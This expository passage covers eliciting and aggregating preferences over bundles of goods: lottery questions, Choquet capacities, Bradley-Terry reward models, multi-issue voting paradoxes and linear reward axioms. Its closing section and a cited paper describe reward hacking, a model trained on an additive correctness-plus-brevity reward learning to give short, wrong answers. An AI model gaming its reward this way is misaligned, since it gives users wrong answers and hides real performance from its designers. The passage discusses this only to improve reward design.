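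Comparing whole bundles can reveal an interaction, but only if the goods appear in enough different combinations. Suppose that everyone in a survey who has ink also has a printer, and the designer learns that having neither is worth 0, the printer alone 1 and the pair 10. An additive reward with 1 point for the printer and 9 for the ink fits these values, and so does $p+i+8pi$. The two rewards differ only in the value they give to ink alone, which nobody in the survey has. Similarly, a designer who shows raters brief answers only when the answers are correct can't learn from the ratings what brevity is worth in a wrong answer.

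For two yes-or-no goods, the designer needs human judgements of all four bundles. For ten goods, if only pairs interact, judgements of 56 of the 1,024 bundles are enough: the empty bundle, each good alone and each pair. These 56 can't reveal a triple term, so the designer should also ask about a few larger bundles and check whether the single and pair terms predict the answers.

### Recovering the printer table

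Two lottery questions recover the whole printer table. The zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, so the designer can set nothing at 0 and the pair at 10. That leaves two unknown values:

1. What chance of getting the pair, and otherwise nothing, is as good as getting the printer for certain? The owner says 10%, so the printer is worth 1.
2. What chance of getting the pair is as good as getting the ink for certain? The owner again says 10%, so the ink is worth 1.

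The interaction term is therefore $10-1-1+0=8$. The same method needs 1,022 questions for ten goods if any combination may interact.

Most people would find it hard to name an exact probability, but easier to say whether they would rather have the printer or a 50% chance of the pair. Each such answer halves the range of possible values. Seven answers per item determine each item's value to within 0.1 points, and so the interaction to within 0.2.

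Answers to lottery questions depend on how people treat probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists misjudging high and low probabilities as one way people systematically depart from maximising expected utility. Someone who treats a 5% chance as if it were 10% would find the printer as good as a 5% chance of the pair. The designer would then value each item at 0.5 and put the interaction at 9 instead of 8.

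We can use prices to check the table without lotteries. The owner would pay \$1 for the printer alone, \$1 for the ink alone, and \$9 for the ink if they already had the printer. These prices give the same table, as long as each dollar is worth the same to the owner whatever else they have.

### Asking about one group of goods at a time

Questions about complete bundles are hard to answer when there are many goods. Braziunas and Boutilier cite research suggesting that people can meaningfully compare options on no more than five or six attributes. Most questions in their method for generalised additive models are therefore about one group of goods at a time.

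Suppose the person who wants headphones and a car mount for their phone has these values:

| Bundle | Value |
|---|---|
| No phone, with or without accessories | 0 |
| Phone | 6 |
| Phone and headphones | 10 |
| Phone and mount | 12 |
| All three | 16 |

The groups are {phone, headphones} and {phone, mount}. In a *local question* about the first group, the person says what chance of getting a phone with headphones, and otherwise nothing, is as good as getting a phone without headphones for sure. If the person has no mount, the answer is 6/10, or 60%. If they have a mount either way, it is 12/16, or 75%. The answer depends on the mount because the mount shares a group with the phone, so the designer has to say whether there is one.

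The question doesn't have to mention a kettle. If a kettle is worth 3 points whatever else the person has, it adds 3 points to both options and the answer stays at 60%. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that, in general, once the question fixes every good that shares a group with the ones being compared, no other good affects the answer.

Local questions measure each group on its own scale. In this example, the phone alone is worth 60% as much as the phone with headphones and 50% as much as the phone with a mount. To put both groups on the same scale, the designer asks *global questions*, which compare complete bundles. The phone with headphones and no mount is as good as a 62.5% chance of all three goods, and the phone with a mount and no headphones is as good as a 75% chance.

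The model can now calculate the value of all three goods, as a fraction of the best bundle's value:

$$0.625+0.75\,(1-0.5)=1.$$

The subtraction prevents the phone from counting twice. The result has to be 1 because all three goods together are the best bundle. A result of 0.9 would mean that either the person made a mistake or the headphones and the mount interact after all.

In general, each group needs two global questions, one about its best combination and one about its worst, with all other goods at their reference levels. If the reference bundle is also the worst bundle, one question per group is enough. An additive model with the same number of single-good terms needs as many global questions, so representing interactions adds work almost entirely in the local questions.

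### Stopping before every value is known

An agent often needs only a few of these values to make a good choice. Braziunas and Boutilier choose questions using *regret*, which is how much better another option would have been. For each option, their method finds the largest regret possible under any utility consistent with the answers so far. It then recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

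For example, suppose an agent must choose between getting the owner a printer for certain and taking a 25% chance of getting the pair. The pair is worth 1, and the printer alone is worth anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Answers so far | Printer's possible value | Worst regret from choosing the printer | Worst regret from choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Prefers a 50% chance of the pair to the printer | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
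| Also prefers a 25% chance of the pair to the printer | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

After two answers, the agent can safely take the gamble, although it still doesn't know that the printer is worth exactly 0.1.

With more options, the method compares its current recommendation with the alternative that could cause the most regret. The next question is about the value that could reduce this regret the most. A value scores highly if it has a wide possible range, a large effect on the comparison and a group with a large scale.

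Braziunas and Boutilier tested the method on two problems with simulated users. The first was choosing a rental car described by 26 attributes, with about 62 billion possible configurations. Its model had 13 groups of at most five attributes and 378 unknown numbers. The second was choosing from 186 apartments described by eight attributes, and its model had five groups and 156 unknown numbers. They averaged the results over 20 random users.

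In the car problem, most versions of the method reduced worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even when they asked only local questions. The exception, which only asked users to compare two combinations directly, without lotteries, worked well for about ten questions and then fell behind. Only the versions that included global questions eliminated the regret.

In an earlier test on the car problem, Braziunas and Boutilier assumed that the group scales were known and chose local questions by how much they expected the answer to improve the final choice. Choosing questions this way at least halved the error after 50 questions, while random questions reduced it by at most 20% after 100.

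The simulated users never made mistakes, and the researchers gave the method the correct groups. A real designer has to find the groups first. If the designer wrongly puts the printer and the ink in separate groups, local questions about the printer won't mention ink, so the answers can't show that the model is wrong.

### Learning the weights of a Choquet integral

The Choquet integral gives a weight to every set of objectives. In *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems*, Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani (2017) measure these weights by asking a person to compare two options. In every question, one option has the top score on some objectives and zero on the rest, and the other has the same score on every objective.

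In the school example, mathematics and physics together have a weight of 0.5. The school might compare a student who has 100 in both sciences and 0 in language with a student who has 60 in all three subjects. The first student's Choquet score is 50 and the second's is 60, so the school prefers the second. From this preference, the designer learns that the two sciences together have a weight below 0.6. The same bound holds for each science alone, because removing an objective never raises a set's weight.

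Similar questions would eventually find the weight of 0.45 for each science alone, which is enough to show that the two are substitutes.

A ranking of sure bundles generally can't show whether goods are complements or substitutes. The school doesn't have to consider lotteries here because the Choquet integral already assumes a scale, on which a student with 60 in everything is worth exactly twice as much as one with 30 in everything. If the school doesn't value marks this way, the method can give the wrong interaction.

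Benabbou and colleagues also choose questions by worst-case regret. With ten objectives there are 1,022 unknown weights, but their method uses at most 19 of them to choose each question, all from the comparison between the current recommendation and its strongest rival. In simulations with ten objectives and 1,000 options, worst-case regret fell below 10% of its initial value after about 20 questions, but was still above 70% when the questions were random. The actual loss from following the recommendation fell below 10% of the initial worst-case regret after about eight questions.

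In a smaller test, asking users to compare two real options reduced regret about as quickly as asking the simple questions. But the simple questions make the calculations much faster. For ten objectives and 1,000 options, finding the first recommendation took 0.014 seconds instead of 276 seconds.

People may find the simple questions strange, since few schools will have to judge a student who scores 100 in two subjects and 0 in the third. This did not affect the simulated users, because the researchers generated each user's answers from a hidden Choquet integral.

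The method also can't reveal that the Choquet integral is the wrong model. Benabbou and colleagues present it as an advantage that no answer can contradict the earlier ones, but this means that someone whose preferences fit no Choquet integral will still get a set of weights. Braziunas and Boutilier say their earlier method also avoids questions that could get an inconsistent answer. A designer using either method should therefore set aside some extra comparisons to test the finished model.

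### Learning from comparisons already collected

Sometimes the designer has a fixed set of comparisons and can't ask for more. If the scores are known, a Choquet integral is linear in its weights, so each comparison becomes a linear inequality and standard software can find weights that fit. Timonin notes that most research on learning these weights assumes the function that scores each objective is already known.

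That assumption can create a false interaction. *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2023) gives the example of someone who prefers scores of (0.5, 0.5) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). No weighted sum of the scores fits this preference, so the paper suggests adding a bonus for doing well on both objectives, such as a positive multiple of the smaller score. But $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ also fits without any interaction, since it gives the balanced option 1.41 and the others 1. If this sum is the person's real utility and the designer fits a model with raw scores, the model will represent diminishing returns as complementarity.

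Herin and colleagues assume the designer has already found the right functions. Their method allows a term for every combination of objectives but penalises each term, so that only the useful ones remain. They tested it on simulated preferences with 500 training comparisons and a little noise. The table shows the share of new comparisons that each model got wrong.

| Objectives | All combinations allowed | Pairs only | Pairs and triples only |
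|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| 12 | 4% | 17% | 23% |
| 16 | 6% | 22% | 49% |

With 16 objectives, the model with pairs and triples was hardly better than guessing. This is probably because most of the hidden interactions involved more than three objectives, so the triple terms fitted noise. The test favours the new method because the researchers generated the preferences from a few randomly chosen combinations. If the interactions in people's real preferences are mostly between pairs of objectives, the pairs-only model may do much better than it did here.

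In *Online Learning of Capacity-Based Preference Models*, Herin, Perny and Sokolovska extend the approach to comparisons that arrive one at a time. The 2023 paper *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* describes a more cautious method, which makes no prediction when the known preferences don't settle which of two bundles is better. In the survey where nobody had ink alone, such a method might make no prediction about whether ink alone is better than the printer, while a fitted sum would rank the ink first.

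### The Bradley-Terry model

The methods for choosing questions treat every answer as reliable. The *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952, allows for mistakes by making the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in utility:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}.$$

If the utilities are equal, the person chooses each option half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, designers commonly use this formula to train a *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons to score a language model's answers.

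The same formula can be written by giving each option a strength $s=e^u$, so that the chance of choosing A is $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. The table shows both forms for a person whose utility for the pair is exactly twice their utility for either item alone.

| Bundle | Utility | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Printer alone | 1 | 2.72 |
| Ink alone | 1 | 2.72 |
| Printer and ink | 2 | 7.39 |
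| Interaction term | 0 | 2.95 |

Both columns predict the same choices between sure bundles, so no number of such choices can show whether the interaction is 0 or 2.95. The designer gets 0 by assuming that choices depend on differences in value, and 2.95 by assuming that they depend on ratios.

Asking the person to choose between two lotteries can help determine whether the utilities or the strengths are their real values. The first lottery gives an equal chance of the pair or nothing, and the second gives an equal chance of either item alone. If the utilities are the real values, both lotteries are worth 1. If the strengths are the real values, the first is worth 4.19 and the second 2.72.

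#### What the percentages measure

If choices depend on differences in reward, the sign of the interaction is easy to find. The goods are complements if the owner chooses the pair over the printer more reliably than they choose the ink over nothing. This holds whenever the probability of a choice is an increasing function of the difference, whether or not that function is logistic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that marketing researchers often use other models of random choice. Models with the same amount of randomness in every comparison give the same sign for the interaction but can give different sizes.

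But how reliably someone chooses one option over another may have little to do with how much more they value it. Someone who never makes mistakes always chooses the pair over the printer and the ink over nothing. Their answers reveal only their ranking, which doesn't determine the interaction. The Bradley-Terry model fits such answers best when the utility differences are infinitely large, so the limit the designer puts on the utilities will determine the estimated interaction.

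Large interactions are hard to measure even when people do make mistakes. In the original printer table, the pair is worth 9 more than the printer alone, so the owner would choose wrongly about once in 8,100 comparisons. If the pair were worth 8 instead of 10, they would choose wrongly about once in 1,100. Telling these cases apart would take thousands of comparisons.

A lottery makes the choice closer. If the same model applies to expected utility, the owner would choose a 25% chance of the pair over the printer 82% of the time if the pair is worth 10, and 73% of the time if it is worth 8. A few hundred answers could be enough to detect this difference. But if the answers come from several people, the percentages also reflect disagreement among those people.

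Assumptions about how people judge also matter when they judge behaviour over time. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares reward functions learnt from the same human preferences under different assumptions. In one model, people judge a short piece of behaviour by the rewards it collects, while in another they judge it by how far it falls short of the best behaviour. The paper also tests ways to make people's answers fit the assumed model, such as training them. A designer could similarly teach raters to judge bundles by which risks they would accept, so that their answers are on the scale the agent will use.

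### Which reward models can represent an interaction

The form of the reward model can rule out an interaction before training starts. Suppose a rater values brevity only in correct answers. For one prompt, a wrong answer is worth 0 at either length, a long correct answer is worth 2, and a brief correct answer is worth 4. The interaction term is $4-2-0+0=2$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater prefers the brief answer to the long one 88% of the time when both are correct, and 50% of the time when both are wrong.

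Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and $b$ be 1 for a brief one, and let each be 0 otherwise.

| Reward model | Score | Can correctness and brevity interact in the same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in named features | $w_c c+w_b b$ | No, unless the designer adds a feature for the combination |
| Weights that vary by prompt $x$ | $w_c(x)\,c+w_b(x)\,b$ | No, but their importance can change between prompts |
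| Unrestricted network | Any function of the prompt and answer | Yes |

The linear model gives brevity the same weight in correct and wrong answers. If the training data contain only the two brevity comparisons, in equal numbers, its best fit predicts 69% for both. Adding the product $cb$ as a third feature lets it fit both percentages.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear reward for each type of person, so one type can care more about brevity than another. But a linear reward can represent an interaction within one person's preferences only if its features already include the combination.

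Weights that vary by prompt don't solve the problem either. They can make brevity important for a quick factual question and unimportant for a request for a detailed report. But for any one prompt, $w_b(x)$ is still a single number, so brevity adds as much reward to a wrong answer as to a correct one.

A designer can easily miss the distinction when pooling data from many prompts. Suppose people prefer brief answers to easy questions, which the language model usually gets right, and long answers to hard questions, which it usually gets wrong. In the pooled data, brevity seems to help correct answers and harm wrong ones. Differences between the prompts could entirely explain this pattern, so the designer should compare answers to the same prompt, including brief and long versions of both correct and wrong answers.

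An unrestricted network can represent the interaction directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a network turns the prompt and answer into features and a final layer takes their weighted sum. The reward can still be non-additive in correctness and brevity, because a single feature can depend on both. For example, a network can compute $\max(0,c+b-1)$, which is 1 only for brief correct answers. The reward $2c+2\max(0,c+b-1)$ gives the rater's values exactly.

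Subramani and colleagues note that many reward models for agents score one step at a time, which assumes a Markov reward. Even an unrestricted network of this kind can't reward completing a pair of shoes unless the state it receives as input records the first shoe.

A network that can represent an interaction may still learn the wrong one. According to the same paper on reward hacking, the usual design can exploit misleading correlations in its training data. If raters never see brief wrong answers, a network that gives such answers high scores fits the data as well as one that gives them low scores. The designer can prevent this by collecting comparisons that cover all four combinations of correctness and brevity.

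## Combining several people's preferences over bundles

A reward that serves several people has to combine values across people as well as across goods. A designer can add up what a bundle is worth to each person while letting each person's value depend on how the goods work together, rather than on a sum of each good's separate value.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate state the premises as follows:

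1. Each person's preferences fit a utility function, whose expected value ranks lotteries.
2. The group's preferences fit one too.
3. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility.

Skalse and Abate describe their result on Markov rewards as the theorem's analogue in reinforcement learning. The theorem's proof follows the same steps as theirs, with lotteries in place of policies and people's utilities in place of the objectives' returns. The theorem's premises allow negative weights, so a designer who wants to exclude them also has to assume that the group prefers an option whenever every member does.

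None of the premises is about goods. If the group's utility is $W=w_1u_1+\dots+w_nu_n$, its interaction term is the same weighted sum of the members' interaction terms. Suppose the printer's owner shares an office with a colleague who values nothing at 0, the printer at 1, the ink at 2 and the pair at 5. The owner's interaction term is 8 and the colleague's is 2. If both weights are 1, the group values nothing at 0, the printer at 2, the ink at 3 and the pair at 15. Its interaction term is 10, so the reward is not additive over the two goods, even though it is additive over the two people.

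The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, and doubling the colleague's numbers would raise the group's interaction term to 12. The designer therefore has to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's. If some people treat the goods as complements and others as substitutes, this decision can change the sign of the group's interaction term.

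### When interactions cancel

Suppose half the people in a group want to print. The other half want a present for a friend, and either item would do.

| Bundle | Wants to print | Wants a present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Printer alone | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Ink alone | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Printer and ink | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interaction term | 8 | −8 | 0 |

An additive reward with 5 points for each item fits the group's average preferences exactly but doesn't fit any individual member's. Adding a product term doesn't help, because the coefficient that best fits the average is 0.

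This may not matter if everyone has to share the same bundle. A designer who wants to maximise average utility then needs only the averages in the last column, even for risky choices. For example, an equal chance of both items or neither is worth 5 to everyone. An equal chance of either item alone is worth 1 to people who want to print and 9 to the others, which also averages 5.

The additive reward fails when an agent gives different bundles to different people. Suppose there are 100 people, 75 printers and 75 ink cartridges. The agent can give a pair to each of the 50 people who want to print and a single item to each of the 50 who want a present, for a total value of 50 × 10 + 50 × 9 = 950. If the agent swaps the two groups' bundles, the total is 550. The additive reward is 750 for both plans.

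A designer can detect the problem by estimating each person's interaction term before averaging. The cancellation also depends on who is in the group. If 60% of the people want to print, the average interaction is 1.6, and the additive reward no longer fits even the average.

Vamplew and colleagues similarly warn that a single utility function for everyone may only reflect average preferences and neglect minority views. They propose giving each person their own utility function over the objectives, then combining the results with a separate rule. They suggest that the PRISM dataset could help, because it records how important each person considers qualities such as factuality and creativity. But one importance score per quality describes only a weighted sum, so to find interactions, a designer would have to examine how each person's overall ratings change with combinations of qualities.

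### Voting on one good at a time

A group can also combine preferences by voting, which doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. But separate votes on each good can fail badly when the goods interact. Suppose a town is voting on a pool, a library and a park. Each voter wants two of the three, and everyone ranks building all three last because they think it would ruin the town.

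| Voter | Pool | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three voters want YYN, YNY and NYY, where Y means yes to a project and N means no. Each project wins by two votes to one, so the town builds all three, although no voter chose that combination.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the winning combination can receive the fewest votes of all eight. In another account of the paradox, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker give the same pattern of votes, with Democrats and Republicans running for three offices. Their example includes only the voters' first choices, so it doesn't show how much anyone dislikes the winner. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that the winner can be every voter's last choice, as in the town.

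Brams and colleagues also prove that deciding issue by issue selects the combination with the highest total score when each ballot gives a combination 1 point for every issue on which they agree and −1 for every issue on which they disagree. In the town, YYY gets 1 point from each voter, for a total of 3. YYN gets 3 points from voter 1 and −1 from each of the others, for a total of 1. Voting on each issue separately therefore treats every voter as having an additive utility, although none of these voters does.

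The three projects are closer to substitutes than complements, but complementary goods cause similar problems. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker) considers two proposals, one for longer prison sentences and one for new prisons. A voter might want both to pass but prefer that neither pass than only one. Longer sentences without new prisons would be the worst outcome for this voter, because prisons are already overcrowded.

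Suppose 101 people vote separately on longer sentences and new prisons. Fifty want both, 50 want neither, and all 100 rank longer sentences without new prisons last. The remaining voter ranks that combination first. Longer sentences then pass by 51 to 50 and new prisons fail by 51 to 50, so the group gets the combination that 100 members consider the worst. With two issues and no abstentions, the winning combination must be at least one voter's first choice, because a majority supports its outcome on each issue and any two majorities share at least one voter.

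Rankings in which a voter's preference on each issue never depends on the other issues are a small share of all possible rankings. Brams and colleagues count 8 out of 24 for two issues and 384 out of 40,320 for three. These counts are weak evidence of how often real voters have dependent preferences, since real preferences aren't random.

Brams and colleagues also examined about 1.7 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990. Voters there passed proposals for forests and parks but rejected one for water projects. Only 5.9% had voted for that combination, while 25.8% had voted for all three proposals and 25.3% for none. Brams and colleagues call the result a dubious compromise. But many people on both sides may have liked it second best, and we can't tell from the ballots whether they did.

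#### Voting on bundles or in sequence

One remedy is to have people vote on whole combinations. Brams and colleagues suggest *approval voting*, in which people mark every combination they find acceptable, or the *Borda count*, in which they rank the combinations and each combination earns points based on its rank. Either method lets a voter favor passing both proposals or neither over passing only one.

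The drawback is the number of combinations. Brams and colleagues think ranking more than about eight combinations is too demanding, and ten yes-or-no goods make 1,024. They estimate that grouping California's 28 propositions into about ten packages would give voters 60 to 90 choices. Someone would also have to decide which propositions belong together, and a poor grouping could still separate complementary ones.

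Another remedy is to vote on one issue at a time and announce each result before the next vote. In the town, once the pool and library have passed, everyone votes against the park. The last vote is always between two complete bundles, so the bundle that everyone ranks last can't win. Lacy and Niou find that sequential voting also prevents the group from choosing a *Condorcet loser*, a bundle that would lose a majority vote against every other bundle. Vote-trading prevents both failures too, and Lacy and Niou note that it is easier in a legislature than in a referendum.

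However, the result can depend on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order can decide whether both proposals pass or neither does. Suppose each of the 101 voters votes on the first issue according to their favourite combination. If the vote on sentences comes first, longer sentences pass. The people who wanted neither proposal then vote for prisons to avoid overcrowding, so both proposals pass. If the vote on prisons comes first, that proposal fails, and then longer sentences fail as well.

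*Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* gives a condition for avoiding these paradoxes that is weaker than requiring every preference to be independent of the other issues. There must be an order of the issues, the same for all voters, in which nobody's preference on an issue depends on later issues once the earlier ones are settled. Diners whose choice of wine depends on the food, but not the reverse, should therefore choose the food first. No such order exists for sentences and prisons, because the preference on each depends on the other.

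Voters may also anticipate the results on other issues. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, point out that a person's vote on one issue matters only when it would decide that issue. Voters should therefore estimate the other results assuming their own vote is decisive, and this estimate may differ from what they expect overall.

### Rules that rank whole bundles

Once each person has evaluated whole bundles, the group still needs a rule for combining their evaluations. Suppose three flatmates can afford one pair of complementary goods, and each good in a pair is worthless to them without the other.

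| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cal | Sum | Product | Lowest | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lens | 20 | 3 | 1 | **24** | 60 | 1 | 3 |
| Printer and ink | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 128 | 2 | **6** |
| Racket and balls | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | **196** | 4 | 5 |
| Kettle and tea | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** | 4 |

The utilitarian sum favours the camera and lens because Ana values them so highly. The *Nash product*, which multiplies the people's utilities, favours the racket and balls. Putting the worst-off person first favours the kettle and tea. The Borda count, with 3 points for a first place and 0 for a last, favours the printer and ink. All four rules can handle the complementary goods because the flatmates evaluated them in pairs. If the designer had asked about each item separately, the flatmates would have rated every item 0.

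The rules need different information:

| Rule | What the designer must know | Complementary goods |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Each person's utilities, in a unit that is comparable between people | Keeps each person's interactions, though opposite ones can cancel |
| Nash product | Each person's utilities above a meaningful zero | Works if the utilities are for whole bundles |
| Worst-off person first | Which person is worse off in each outcome, and by how much if there is risk | Works if the utilities are for whole bundles |
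| Borda count | Each person's ranking of all the bundles | Works for sure bundles but doesn't measure the interactions |

The flatmates example shows why this information matters. If the designer measures Cal's utilities in a smaller unit, which multiplies them by 5, the kettle and tea have the largest sum. The racket and balls still have the largest Nash product, because every product increases by the same factor. Vamplew and colleagues report that some researchers prefer the Nash product for this reason. But adding 10 to all of Cal's utilities gives the printer and ink the largest Nash product, while the ranking by sum stays the same.

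Vamplew and colleagues also describe the *generalised Gini* rule, which lies between the sum and the worst-off rule. It sorts the people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the racket and balls win with 33 points. The rule requires utilities that are fully comparable between people.

The Borda count uses only each person's ranking and doesn't compare utilities between people, so the result would be the same if Ana valued the camera and lens at 9 instead of 20. But its scores can't replace utilities in risky choices, because one step in a ranking may represent a tiny gain or a huge one. A bundle's score also depends on which other bundles are on the list.

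### Concern for equality

The Nash product and the worst-off rule make the group's reward non-additive even when no goods are complementary. Suppose Ana and Ben each value a meal at 1. Under the worst-off rule, the group's reward is 1 if both eat and 0 if only one does. The interaction term between their meals is therefore 1, although each person values their own meal the same whether or not the other eats.

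The difference between this rule and Harsanyi's shows up in lotteries. Suppose one lottery gives an equal chance that Ana and Ben both eat or that neither does, while a second gives an equal chance that only Ana eats or that only Ben does. Each person has a one-half chance of a meal in both lotteries, so premise 3 requires the group to be indifferent. A group that prefers the first lottery because neither person goes hungry while the other eats rejects that premise. Premise 3 is similar to additive independence, but it applies to people instead of goods, making the group ignore whether good outcomes for different people occur together.

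A designer could instead take the minimum of the two people's *expected* utilities. Both lotteries then score 0.5, as premise 3 requires. But this rule conflicts with premise 2, because a coin flip between feeding only Ana and feeding only Ben scores 0.5, while each of those outcomes scores 0 when it is certain. For the same reason, no Markov reward can reproduce the minimum of average returns.

The designer can separate concern for equality from complementarity by imagining a group of identical people who always receive the same bundle. Everyone then has the same utility, so the average utility, the lowest utility and the $n$th root of the Nash product for $n$ people all equal one person's utility. Since there is no inequality between people, any remaining interaction comes from the goods.

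This check is useful because concern for equality can also restore an interaction that averaging had cancelled. In the group where half the people want to print and half want a present, the worst-off rule gives values of 0, 1, 1 and 10 when everyone shares the same bundle. These match the values of the people who want to print, because they are never better off than the others. The group's interaction term is 8 again, although the average interaction term is still 0.

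### Fitting one linear reward to many people

Designers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons also choose a rule for combining those people's preferences. If the model can give each answer any score, training it with the Bradley-Terry formula on complete comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) credit this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues and study rewards that must be a weighted sum of the answers' features.

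In their model, each person also ranks answers by a weighted sum, with their own weights. Ge and colleagues ask whether the group's reward meets two requirements:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some weighted sum gives a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the reward produces that ranking.

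They prove that the usual training methods, including Bradley-Terry, can fail both, even with everyone's complete ranking.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why with a one-voter example. The voter gives two features weights of 0.1 and 1. Answers A, B and C have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so the voter scores them 0.1, 0 and 0.009 and prefers C to B. Suppose the designer requires the squares of the reward's two weights to sum to at most 1. The best fit then puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that widens A's large lead over B and C. As a result, C scores about −0.01, below B's 0. When voters disagree, their opposing comparisons limit the size of the weights in a similar way, even if the designer sets no limit.

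Ge and colleagues propose a different method. It first counts how many other answers each answer beats in a majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the answer with the most wins among those that some weighted sum can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The method meets both requirements, but it assumes that each person's ranking fits a weighted sum.

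Later work changes the training instead. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), Xiao and colleagues (2025) met both requirements by training on majority preferences with an unrestricted reward. Procaccia and colleagues (2025) reweighted the comparisons so that adding near-copies of an answer doesn't distort the result.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, and prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. A polynomial can include product terms like the 8 points for having both a printer and ink, so adding interaction terms doesn't remove the problem. When each term involves at most two features, their counterexample uses only eight answers and three voters. Pareto optimality can also fail when the reward is a small neural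 network with one hidden layer.

Changing the data can restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums. The proof assumes that the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point in all directions equally often. Real datasets won't meet this condition exactly, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even when they do. Still, the result gives designers a reason to collect more comparisons of the kinds that are rare in their data.

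#### When the voters' own preferences interact

Complementary goods break the assumption that each person's preferences fit a weighted sum, unless the features already include the combinations. For example, suppose each of the town's three voters ranks their favourite two-project bundle first, followed by the other two-project bundles, the single projects, no projects, and finally all three projects. Suppose also that their preferences together treat the projects symmetrically.

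The Bradley-Terry fit then gives each project the same weight, $w$. In one voter's ranking, the preferred bundle has more projects in 15 comparisons and fewer in 7. The differences in the number of projects add up to 18 in the first group and 12 in the second, so the best $w$ is positive. The fitted reward therefore ranks building all three projects first, although every voter ranked it last. Complete rankings of the bundles didn't help, because the reward still had to score each project separately.

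Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that people's preferences fit weighted sums. They give each answer an adjustable extra score, called *slack*, and find the smallest total slack that lets the reward meet the requirements. Suppose every diner prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat. A weighted sum of wine features and food features cannot satisfy both of these unanimous preferences. If the better wine must score at least 1 point more than the worse one with each food, the total slack must be at least 2. The designer can reach this minimum by adding 1 point to each of the two well-matched meals, which supplies the interaction term missing from the weighted sum.

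But each slack value belongs to one answer in the data, so it can't help score new answers. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method, which also penalises the weighted sum for each required comparison it gets wrong, and then uses the sum without the slack. On *Machine Deliberation*, a dataset of people's preferences, this sum violated the requirements 16.12% less often than one trained with Bradley-Terry. It is still a weighted sum, so for new meals it will give the highest score to the same wine with fish as with meat.

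## Training language models on combined rewards and checking the result

Suppose a designer scores a language model's answers for correctness and brevity, and users care about brevity only when the answer is correct. An equal-weight sum gives a wrong short answer the same reward as a correct long one. The designer can fix this with a *conditional reward*, which adds the brevity score only when the answer is correct.

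| Answer | Equal-weight sum | Brevity paid only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

The conditional reward has an interaction term of 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, while the sum's is 0.

Training makes the sum's error worse, because a model can learn to shorten its answers more easily than it can learn to be right. Suppose long answers to a question are correct with probability $p < 1$ and short answers with probability $q$. The sum gives long answers an average reward of $p$ and short answers $q+1$, which is always more. Training therefore favours short answers even if shortening makes every one of them wrong. The conditional reward gives averages of $p$ and $2q$, so short answers do better only if they are more than half as likely to be correct as long ones.

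Giving brevity a smaller weight in the sum helps, but not on hard questions. Suppose the weight is 0.25 and the model gets a question right 20% of the time with a long answer and never with a short one. Long answers then earn 0.2 on average and short ones earn 0.25, so the model learns to give short, wrong answers. With the same weight in the conditional reward, long answers still earn 0.2 on average, but short ones earn nothing.

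### Ways to combine the scores

Designers often score answers with a weighted checklist, or *rubric*. A judge, usually another language model, decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the sum of those items' weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes instructions for writing a rubric, in which omitting an "Essential" item invalidates the response, while brevity is at most "Optional". A weighted sum can't enforce this distinction. If an essential item is worth 5 points and optional items are worth 1 each, satisfying five optional items makes up for missing the essential one.

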